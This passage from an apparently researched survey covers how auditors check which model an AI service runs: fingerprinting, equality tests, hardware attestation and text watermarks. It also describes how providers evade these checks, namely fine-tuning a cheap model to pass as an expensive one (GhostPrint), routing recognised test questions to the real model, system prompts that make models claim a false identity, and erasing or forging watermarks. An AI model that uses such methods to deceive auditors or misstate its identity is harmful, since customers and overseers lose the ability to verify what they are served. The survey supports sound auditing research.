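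In a test with 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced by one that was cheaper or in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but 16 comparisons are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 17% of honest services would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 comparisons. The method is more practical than a fixed list of questions because the auditor can keep generating new ones that look like ordinary requests.

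### Recovering a model's ancestry

Developers often build new models from existing ones, and the new model may keep some of the old one's behavior. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from DeepSeek V3, was closest to three DeepSeek models.

Heavy post-training can hide a model's ancestry. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Failing to find a resemblance is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

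Models also pick up habits from text that other models wrote, so two models may answer alike even if neither descends from the other. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned the same Qwen base model separately on Llama's responses and on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Parikh found that the commercial model Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest match, but cautions that this doesn't prove that one derives from the other. Text added to each message before it reaches the model may also shape Palmyra's answers.

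Token counts are another outward sign of shared ancestry that can fail on new models. Services report how many tokens a message contains, and the number depends on the tokenizer. Matching counts show that two services process text in the same way, which unrelated models can also do. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes an ancestry test based on these counts that was perfect on the models used to develop it. On models held back for the final test, it could assess only half of the pairs, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those.

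Anyone who can inspect the weights has much better evidence. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, cite research in which methods that compare weights directly were nearly perfect, while methods that use only answers were less reliable. They argue that much of the information about the weights is lost on the way to the answer. Their mathematical argument considers a single unit of a neural network, with input *X*, weight *W*, constant *K* and nonlinear function *f*:

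*Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*)

Shao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the rate at which a model's output changes with its input carries at least four times as much Fisher information about the model's weights as the output itself does. Fisher information reflects how precisely an observer could estimate the weights. A real model has billions of weights, so the proof doesn't establish how much better a practical test will be, but it does suggest looking at how answers change when the question changes slightly. Shao and colleagues do this by replacing words with others of similar meaning, and they report better results than earlier methods that rely only on answers.

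*SetPrint* (2026) also compares changes in responses, and it scored best among the training-free methods it tested. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, instead uses differences in how vulnerable models are to inputs that override their instructions. The fingerprint is meant to survive post-training and quantization.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can prepare better evidence of ancestry by planting a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a version in which the owner sends a secret prompt to a suspected copy and checks for the trained response. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give an arbitrary secret response by chance, so a match can be much stronger evidence than a shared favourite number. Pasquini and colleagues describe a version that uses cryptographic hashes to check the responses to a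 fixed set of prompts, which makes it harder for someone to claim a model based on a coincidental answer. Hu and colleagues note that planting a signal doesn't help with models that are already public. It also doesn't help a customer who wants to check a service but has no control over the model's training. The secret may work only once, because after the owner reveals the prompt to prove a claim, anyone running another copy can block it.

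## Tests for whether a service has swapped its model

A customer checking an AI service only needs to know whether it answers as the advertised model would, not which model it runs. An equality test checks this by comparing the service's answers with those from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three such tests, and all three distinguished every pair of different models tested. But when the researchers added a system prompt to the correct model, two of the tests rejected it more than half the time.

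### What the tests count as equal

The simplest test would be to set the temperature to zero and check whether a service's answers are identical to those from a known copy of the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 questions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. The researchers suspect that small variations in how graphics chips calculate and differences between companies' software caused the mismatches. Testers therefore compare distributions of answers instead.

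An equality test assumes that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. The tester rejects the service if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, so the test should reject about 5% of services for which the assumption is true. The test's power is the share of real differences it detects.

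A service running the right model can still fail these tests, because quantization, fine-tuning, a different temperature or a hidden instruction can also change the distribution of its outputs.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a model to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. They measure the similarity of two continuations of the same extract by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

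MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If the models are the same, a reference answer and a service answer should also match at about 20 positions, which makes the MMD about 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 14, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12.

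A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 12 is more than chance would produce. The tester pools all the answers, shuffles them and splits them into two new sets of the original sizes. Because these sets mix both sources at random, any discrepancy between them is due to chance. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 20 of the 1,000 shuffles give an MMD of 12 or more, the p-value is 0.02.

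The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the right model, but the results varied widely. It always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but rejected an 8-bit copy only 8% of the time, barely more often than the original. Cai and colleagues found power below 20% for the smaller quantized model they tested. Different models are easier to tell apart. Even with a harder version of the test that compares characters, Gao and colleagues always detected swaps outside the Llama family. On commercial services, their test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (each endpoint is an address at which a company serves a named model).

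Comparing answers position by position can miss a difference between models. For example, one model might answer "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "red pear" and "green apple". Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so this comparison gives an MMD of zero even though the models never give the same answer.

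### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the service. The questions come from real ChatGPT conversations, so the audit is hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. However, the tester must run a trusted copy of the model locally, so the method works only for models with downloadable weights.

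For each of 100 questions, the tester collects one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. The tester then uses the local copy to score every answer. At each step in an answer, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high.

The tester then calculates *r*, the fraction of the 100 local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model in the same way, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and about ten of the 100 questions should give a value in each tenth of that range. If the service's answers are consistently more surprising than the local ones, the values bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the values are from an even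 spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [ (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎ ]²

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. The tester rejects the service if ω² is larger than chance would explain.

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with MMD, limiting each test to 100 requests to the service. They simulated a provider that sent some requests to a 4-bit copy of the model, and averaged each test's statistical power over every proportion from none to all. For Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39% and MMD 21%. For Llama 3.2 3B, they were nearly tied, at 64% and 63%. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The 100-request limit put MMD at some disadvantage, since Gao and colleagues had used about 250 answers.

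In the same study, a trivial difference misled MMD about one of the live services. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of Mistral's answers, which shifted every character by one position, and MMD rejected the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

### Counting which tools a model picks

Many programs let a model use tools by sending it a list of functions, such as one that creates a calendar event. The model replies with the function to call. Some services return only this call, so the other two tests have no text to compare.

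AgentProv offers the model several tools that do the same job. For the request "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm", the choices are create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event, all with identical descriptions. Wang and colleagues use 20 such templates and collect 50 responses to each, shuffling the order of the tools every time. They also count responses that call no tool or contain a badly formed call.

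The statistic is again an MMD, but two responses count as similar only if they chose the same tool on the same template. Apart from a constant factor, it then reduces to a sum over every tool on every template:

Σ (share of reference responses choosing the tool − share of service responses choosing it)²

If the reference picks create_event in 40 of 50 responses and the service picks it in 20 of 50, that tool adds (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 to the test statistic. A permutation test that shuffles responses only within each template sets the threshold.

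Wang and colleagues ran all three tests on 36 downloadable models, which form 630 pairs. Each test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs. When both sets of answers came from the same model, Model Equality Testing and AgentProv made no false rejections, and the rank test made two in 36, about what a 5% significance level would produce. AgentProv doesn't seem to depend on familiar tool names, since it still separated all 66 pairs among 12 models when the tools had random names.

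### The right model with added instructions

Companies that resell a model often put their own instructions before the customer's message. To see how this affects the tests, Wang and colleagues compared each of five models with itself, adding a system prompt on one side only. Because the weights were identical, any rejection was a false positive if taken as evidence that the model had been swapped.

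| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 rejected | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 67% | 53% | 7% |

The two text-based tests respond to any change in wording, but a short instruction rarely changes which calendar tool a model prefers. AgentProv made one false rejection, of Gemma 3 1B, which began to format its tool calls differently under the long prompt.

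The 7% comes from one rejection in 15 trials, on five local models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each. Even if the trials were independent, a true rate of 25% would produce at most one rejection about 8% of the time. Another experiment used six models and excluded Gemma. AgentProv made no false rejections when the added prompt was a safety policy, but it rejected two of the six models when the prompt set rules for calling tools. Model Equality Testing rejected four of the six under either prompt, and the rank test rejected all six.

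AgentProv's tolerance can also be a drawback. It accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B that both text-based tests rejected, and a customer who has paid for the full-precision model would want to know about the compression.

Current commercial models have the same problem with short answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, calculate a p-value for each question and combine the five so that one very small value can decide the result. For example, a p-value of 0.001 on one question and 0.5 on the other four gives a combined value of about 0.005. The test separated 16 recent models well and cost less than five cents per audit for the four models they priced. They then changed the settings of those four without changing the models themselves. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or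 a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but some changes made GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash fail often. When given an added instruction about the style or format of its answer, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time.

One remedy is to allow for harmless variation when setting the threshold. Fang and colleagues, who test factual recall, first measure how often the reference model's answers differ from its own earlier ones. They calculate a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate and reject a service only if its answers differ from the reference model's significantly more often than the bound. Across six configurations of five models, they caught all 60 substitutions and had no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution, though 30 trials is a small sample. None of the four competing methods they ran both caught every substitution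 and avoided false alarms.

Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough sample makes even a harmless difference statistically significant. An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and the service passes only if there is enough evidence that it is. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests of this kind based on MMD. The tester still has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

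### Providers that try to pass

Wang and colleagues also tested AgentProv against providers that try to avoid detection. Instructing GPT-4o mini to behave like GPT-4o didn't work, even when the prompt described GPT-4o's tool choices and gave examples. Fine-tuning was more effective: a small Qwen model trained on a larger one's choices passed on the 48 templates used in training, but failed on 12 new ones. The test used only one pair of models, and the p-value on the new templates was 0.013, so the result is only modest evidence that imitation doesn't carry over to templates outside the training set.

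Mixing the two models hid the swap better. AgentProv no longer detected GPT-4o mini once the real GPT-4o handled half the requests, or GPT-5.4 mini once the real GPT-5.4 handled 40%. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits the gain from cheating, but a provider could still send half or more of its traffic to the cheaper model. A provider that recognises the test questions could send only those to the real model, so Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some templates private and replacing them regularly.

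### Repeating the test over time

A service may also change after passing its first audit. Stability Monitor, a system by Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeats the comparison every few hours. Each round sends 800 short requests and converts the first token of each answer into a vector. It then calculates the energy distance from the first round, which resembles MMD but uses distances in place of similarities:

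energy distance = 2 × average distance between the rounds − average distance within each round

The last term is subtracted once for each of the two rounds. A permutation test again supplies the p-value.

Testing an unchanged service every hour at the 5% level would produce more than one false alarm a day on average. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence across rounds and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. The latest round then becomes the new baseline.

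Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on five kinds of change to a model they hosted. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms. But the monitor compares a service only with its own past, so it would not detect a provider that had used the wrong model from the first day.

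### From "different" to "substituted"

In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Stability Monitor had detected a real change, but it would have been wrong to accuse Parasail of swapping the model.

A test can show that a service's answers differ from the original model's, but substitution is only one possible reason. How strongly a rejection supports substitution depends on the alternative explanation. If a test rejects every substitute and 5% of unmodified services, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the realistic alternative is an honest company that adds a system prompt, the ratio falls to about 1.5 for Model Equality Testing and 1.9 for the rank test, based on Wang and colleagues' rejection rates. AgentProv's ratio would be about 15,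 though that figure rests on a single false rejection.

A service can fail these tests without a model swap if the company adds hidden text to the tester's message. The company has probably done so if the service reports more input tokens than the message should contain. Wang and colleagues found extra tokens at five of nine commercial endpoints. Model Equality Testing rejected all five and the rank test rejected four, while AgentProv rejected only the one with the most added text, 25 tokens. These results are consistent with hidden prompts causing the other rejections, but three of the five endpoints had only one extra token, and a company could both add a prompt and swap the model.

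Naming the suspected substitute can make a false accusation worse. After a rejection, Miao and colleagues can search a list of candidate models for the one whose stored answers best match the service's. In simulations where every request went to a substitute on the list, this identified the substitute 99.9% of the time with ten answers per question. But this version of the search leaves the advertised model off the list, so if the service is still running that model and an added prompt caused the rejection, the search will pick the wrong one.

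Stronger evidence of the cause requires the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a protected area of the chip that can certify which software and weights it has loaded. In their trial, this reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. The customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a provider that wants to hide a substitution has little reason to offer the certificate.

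## Experiments in making one model pass for another

A provider that sells an expensive model and secretly serves a cheap one can train the cheap one to pass some of the customer's tests. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters passed as a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family 95% of the time, although its general ability did not improve. The same kind of training barely helped against Model Equality Testing, and nobody has tried it on one-word fingerprints.

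### Recognising test questions and rewriting answers

A provider can pass a test without imitating the real model if it can recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues point out that this defeats tests with fixed, well-known questions. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* describes a trial in which a small program learned to tell LLMmap's crafted questions from everyday conversation. Cheap models then passed LLMmap's test as a larger model from the same family 35% to 70% of the time. The method didn't help them against the classifier by Sun and colleagues, which uses answers to everyday questions. It also never worked against LLMmap when the cheap model came from a different family, perhaps because a few of that model's answers still reached LLMmap.

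Mixing the two models, which hid swaps from AgentProv, also works against Model Equality Testing. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test rejected the service about as rarely as it would reject an honest one. But a provider saves little by substituting so few answers.

Other checks rely on what a service reports about itself. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt telling them that they were LLaMA, and the models usually identified themselves as LLaMA. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), a test service passed off Kimi as GLM-5.3 by falsifying the token counts it reported. The service passed a check of the counts alone but failed a second check because the model still gave its name as Kimi. A system prompt like Cai and colleagues' might have hidden the name too.

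Rewriting a model's answers hides its identity better than it makes the model pass for another. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) had a second model reword each answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy from at least 90% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model, with little change in meaning. But a customer checking for a particular model will reject an answer that resembles a different one. When cheap models rewrote their own answers in a more expert manner, LLMmap accepted them as the larger model from the same family 20%, 40% and 0% of the time for three pairs of models. Showing the cheap models five of the larger model's answers as examples got them past Sun and colleagues' classifier up to 71% of the time, but past LLMmap at most 15%.

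### GhostPrint

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* introduces GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes the cheap model instead. In this attack, the provider knows how the customer's test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. This assumption is reasonable because auditors have to publish their method so that others can check their work.

The provider first collects the expensive model's answers to suitable questions and trains the cheap model to reproduce them. In some versions, the cheap model also learns to match another model's probabilities for each next token. Optionally, the cheap model then writes several answers to each question, the provider scores them with its own copy of the test, and training continues on the most convincing ones. Training changes only a small set of add-on weights, which keeps the cost down.

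The researchers tried GhostPrint on three pairs of models and held back a fifth of the questions for testing. The table shows how often each test accepted the cheap model as the expensive one, before and after training, and how often it accepted the expensive model itself.

| Cheap model → claimed model | Test | Before | After | Real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B → Gemma 7B | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
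| | Sun and colleagues' classifier | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| | Model Equality Testing | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B → Qwen2 7B | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| | Sun and colleagues' classifier | 7% | 71% | 99% |
| | Model Equality Testing | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| Phi-3 3.8B → Phi-3 14B | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 91% |
| | Sun and colleagues' classifier | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| | Model Equality Testing | 43% | 60% | 97% |

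Before the attack, LLMmap was about 8 times as likely to accept the real Gemma 7B as the 2B model (0.92 vs. 0.12). Afterwards it was about equally likely to accept either, so an acceptance no longer helped to tell them apart.

The imitation was superficial, though. After tuning, Gemma 2B solved 9% of the problems in a school mathematics benchmark, slightly fewer than before, while the real 7B model solved 50%. A customer could therefore detect this swap with a few dozen maths problems, unless the provider recognised them and sent them to the real model. The gap was much smaller for Phi-3, at 78% against 86%.

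The results for Model Equality Testing are weaker than they appear in the table. The researchers trained six versions of each cheap model and reported the best result on each test. Averaged over all six, the acceptance rates were 11% for Gemma, 35% for Qwen2 and 39% for Phi-3, compared with 7%, 33% and 43% without training. Each rate comes from only 30 trials, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

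The test was also much weaker than usual. Each trial used ten answers to a single question, whereas Gao and colleagues used about 250 answers to 25 questions. The GhostPrint researchers report that 1,000 answers were enough to reject every tuned model. But they also report an average p-value of 0.086 for one Phi-3 version at what they call the strong budget, which would mean it passed. They consider 1,000 answers impractical for frequent audits, but an occasional audit of that size seems affordable, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of their 1,000-request audit at well under a dollar.

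Choosing the best version for each test also hides how hard it is to pass several tests at once. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed Sun and colleagues' classifier only 31% of the time. The researchers therefore built a combined version, with add-on weights for all three tests and a component that controls the mix. An auditor who required a pass on every test would have accepted it at most 17% of the time for Gemma, 27% for Qwen2 and 51% for Phi-3, because a model can't pass all three tests more often than it passes the hardest one. But the real models would also fail such an audit more often than they fail any single test.

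The two detectors disagreed more when a model imitated one from another family. Gemma 2B never passed LLMmap as Qwen2 7B, and Qwen2 1.5B passed as Gemma 7B only 6% of the time. Sun and colleagues' classifier, however, accepted the two imitations 95% and 97% of the time, compared with about 1% before training. It only had to choose between the cheap model and the expensive one. Models from different families probably differ in obvious ways that training can remove, and the classifier must then label any answer that no longer resembles the cheap model as the expensive one. LLMmap chose among 52 models, so an imperfect imitation could also resemble one of the other 50.

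All six models date from 2024, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. The experiments don't show whether a small current model could pass as a leading commercial one.

### Bruckner's argument about full imitation

Bruckner argues that one-word fingerprints would withstand both recognition and imitation. An auditor can reword or translate everyday questions endlessly, so a provider can't keep a complete list of them. Bruckner hasn't tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes, but an auditor could avoid this problem by also asking the trusted copy each reworded question. He considers imitating a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions "tantamount to running" that model.

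GhostPrint's success against LLMmap is little evidence for or against this argument, because LLMmap uses a narrow, recognisable kind of question. The tuned models passed on unseen questions, but these came from the same pool as the training questions. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model failed on new templates.

The results for Sun and colleagues' classifier do count against part of the argument because that test uses everyday conversation. Within families, the tuned models passed it 59% to 71% of the time without becoming more capable. Running them should cost about as much as before, since the add-on weights are small. A cheap model can sound like an expensive one on everyday questions while the provider keeps nearly all the savings. But the classifier only determines which of two models an answer resembles more, whereas Bruckner's test checks whether the answers occur in the right proportions.

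Model Equality Testing is closer to Bruckner's test because it also compares distributions of answers. On average, training made almost no difference to its results, which fits Bruckner's argument. A theorem in the GhostPrint paper also supports his argument. It shows, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of limited fine-tuning can't make a weaker model match a stronger one on every input.

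The weak point is that an auditor never tests every input. The median entropy of the answers to Bruckner's 40 questions was only 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. A small model might learn to answer 47 as often as Claude Sonnet 5 does without learning anything else from it. GhostPrint did not attack one-word fingerprints, so this remains untested. An experiment could train a small model on the numbers and colours that a large one names most often, then ask both to name trees and cities. If the imitation carried over to the new questions, Bruckner's argument would be seriously weakened.

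### Hiding a planted fingerprint

People who attack planted fingerprints usually want to hide a model's origin. In 2024, for example, the developers of Llama3-V released it without crediting the Chinese model they had based it on, and withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' behavior. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) is about someone who serves a copied model and wants to keep the original's owner from recognizing it. The copier has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the owner's secret prompts.

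Nasery and colleagues attacked ten methods of fingerprinting a model. Most of the methods plant a fingerprint through training, but two search for strange inputs that draw a distinctive reply from an unmodified model. The best attacks hid all the fingerprints for eight methods, 94% for another and 65% for the last, while the copied models kept roughly 90% or more of their scores on standard benchmarks. These are the highest success rates, and some are lower if the owner checks less strictly. For example, the rate for a method called FPEdit was about 90% when the owner accepted the secret reply anywhere in the response.

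The attacks exploited four weaknesses:

- Owners often look for an exact reply that the model has memorised. The copier can block the words the model is most likely to say, which changes the reply.
- Models are unusually confident about memorised replies. The copier can therefore interfere only when the confidence looks suspicious and leave most ordinary answers alone. Training the fingerprint in less firmly would lower the confidence, but later fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.
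- Some secret prompts are gibberish. A small language model can spot them, and the service can refuse to answer.
- One method trains the model to favour certain words when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health. The preference leaks into other text, where the copier can study it and learn to suppress it.

The last method held out best. An owner could also combine the evidence from many questions. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further attacks, such as merging the copied model with others or making it reason before it answers.

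Keeping the prompts secret can make a fingerprint harder to evade. Hu and colleagues tested their prompt-injection fingerprint against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Attackers who knew the exact prompts could escape detection completely, but the test still detected nearly all the copies when attackers knew only the general method.

### Hardware that certifies the model

A secret can also protect a customer's test if the provider cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor assign each model a secret list of words. A small add-on makes the model use those words more often in the summary of its reasoning that accompanies an answer, and the auditor counts them. But if separate systems produce the summary and the answer, a provider could use the right model for the summary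 and a cheaper one for the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the answer to a model requires either a further link between the summary and the answer or certification of the system that produced the answer.

The protected chips suggested by Cai and colleagues can provide such certification, known as attestation. The protected area spans the processor and the graphics chip, and the machine's operator can't read or alter it. When the system starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer compares this digest with the digest of published code that someone has inspected. That code computes a second digest from the model's weights, so a smaller or compressed model would give a different result. Software inside the protected area also creates its own encryption key, which lets the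 customer confirm that messages go there and not to another machine.

In Cai and colleagues' trial of Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, the loss of output was small only when the service was busy. Output fell by 15% with a single request, from 117 to 99 tokens a second, but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Even then, the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

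Attestation removes the need to judge a model by its habits, but the customer has to trust both the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the code. The protection also varies between chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its own memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt both, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how they release a session's keys only after the certificates are verified. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that designers of protected hardware have increasingly given up resistance to physical attacks for speed. This matters to a customer who suspects the provider, because the provider may own the machines.

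Anyone can download an open model and compute the digest of its weights. For a proprietary model, the customer has only the digest the company supplies. A match shows that the service is running the same weights as before, but the customer has to trust the company about which model those weights belong to.

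## Watermarks: how they are planted, erased and forged

Rewriting a text with a second language model usually erases its watermark. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks, and rewriting removed on average between 79% and 95% of the marks that the detectors had found. Forgery is harder but possible. In *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on only 100 pairs of texts forged one watermark in 62.0% of attempts. A strong watermark signal is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could still be forged.

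### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a design that many later watermarks build on. It acts after the model has scored every possible next token and before the software draws one. For each new token, the provider's software takes four steps:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the preceding few, and computes a number from them with a hash function. The same inputs always give the same number, but nobody without the key can predict it.
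2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ, might be a quarter or a half.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "big" and "large" each have a 50% probability and only "big" is green, the probability of "big" rises to 88%. If "Obama" has a 99.9% probability after "Barack" and is red, its probability falls only to about 99.3%. The watermark therefore mainly affects words that have plausible alternatives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, which would sometimes make it impossible to write "Barack Obama".

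The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 90 of them green, and γ is 0.25. Unmarked text of that length would have about 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5.

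By the usual normal approximation, about one unmarked text in 30 billion would score that high. The exact binomial calculation gives about one in 1.5 billion, so the approximation overstates the evidence this far from the average, but coincidence is a poor explanation either way. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed.

At that threshold, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector identified 98.4% of marked 200-token texts from a small model and flagged none of about 500 unmarked ones. With δ = 1, detection fell to 76.7%. Most of the misses were predictable texts. In one, the model had reproduced an apparently memorised newspaper quote from a footballer, which left no choices for the watermark to influence.

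Repetition can cause false alarms, because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times will have a surplus of green tokens. Counting each pair only once solves this.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the scheme by four parameters: the hash function, the number of preceding tokens it uses, the green share and the boost. Using more preceding tokens makes the watermark harder for outsiders to work out but easier to erase. If the green list depends on one token, an outsider can tabulate which words tend to follow which. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that a complete table would require about 2.5 billion tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000, though a partial table could already be useful. If the list depends on two tokens, the figure rises to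 125 trillion. With five, however, changing a single word also scrambles the colours of the next five, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three for the basic scheme.

### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

A sampling-based watermark changes how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, Google's SynthID-Text, as a knockout tournament between candidate tokens.

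In a three-layer tournament, the software first draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. It uses a secret key and the four preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary three random scores, each 0 or 1. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first score in each pair, breaking ties at random. The four winners then compete on their second scores, and the last two on their third. The overall winner becomes the next token.

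Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. Actually running a tournament of that size would require more than a billion candidates per token, but software can directly calculate each token's probability of winning.

The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more. How much more depends on how much choice the model had. In a single layer, the two candidates are sometimes the same token, which then scores 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three-quarters of the time, and that one wins. With *C* as the probability that both candidates are the same token, this gives

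P(score = 1) = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

If the model is choosing evenly among four words, *C* is 0.25 and the winner scores 1 about 69% of the time. Over 200 such tokens, one layer would give a z of about 5.3. If one word has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, the winner scores 1 only 52% of the time, and 200 tokens would give a z of about 0.7. Further layers add evidence, but each reduces the remaining choice, so later layers contribute less. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models and models tuned on human feedback tend to be more certain of their next word, which makes their text harder to watermark.

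Averaged over all possible keys, this design doesn't favour any word. A random key is equally likely to give each token a score of 0 or 1, so each token wins as often as the model's own probabilities imply. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion. The green list lacks it because the boost to green tokens makes unlikely words more common.

Google tested how watermarking affected quality in its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side didn't prefer either version. On the open model Gemma 7B, the watermark increased the time per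 token only slightly, from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

The ratings of the 20 million responses in the live test are strong evidence that users don't notice the mark. The test didn't measure how well the mark survives editing.

### Light editing, mixing and predictable text

When someone replaces a word, the detector loses that word's score and also the scores of the next few words, whose random numbers depended on it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, work out the effect. If an editor replaces a share *e* of the tokens at random and each score depends on *h* preceding tokens, the share of the signal that survives is

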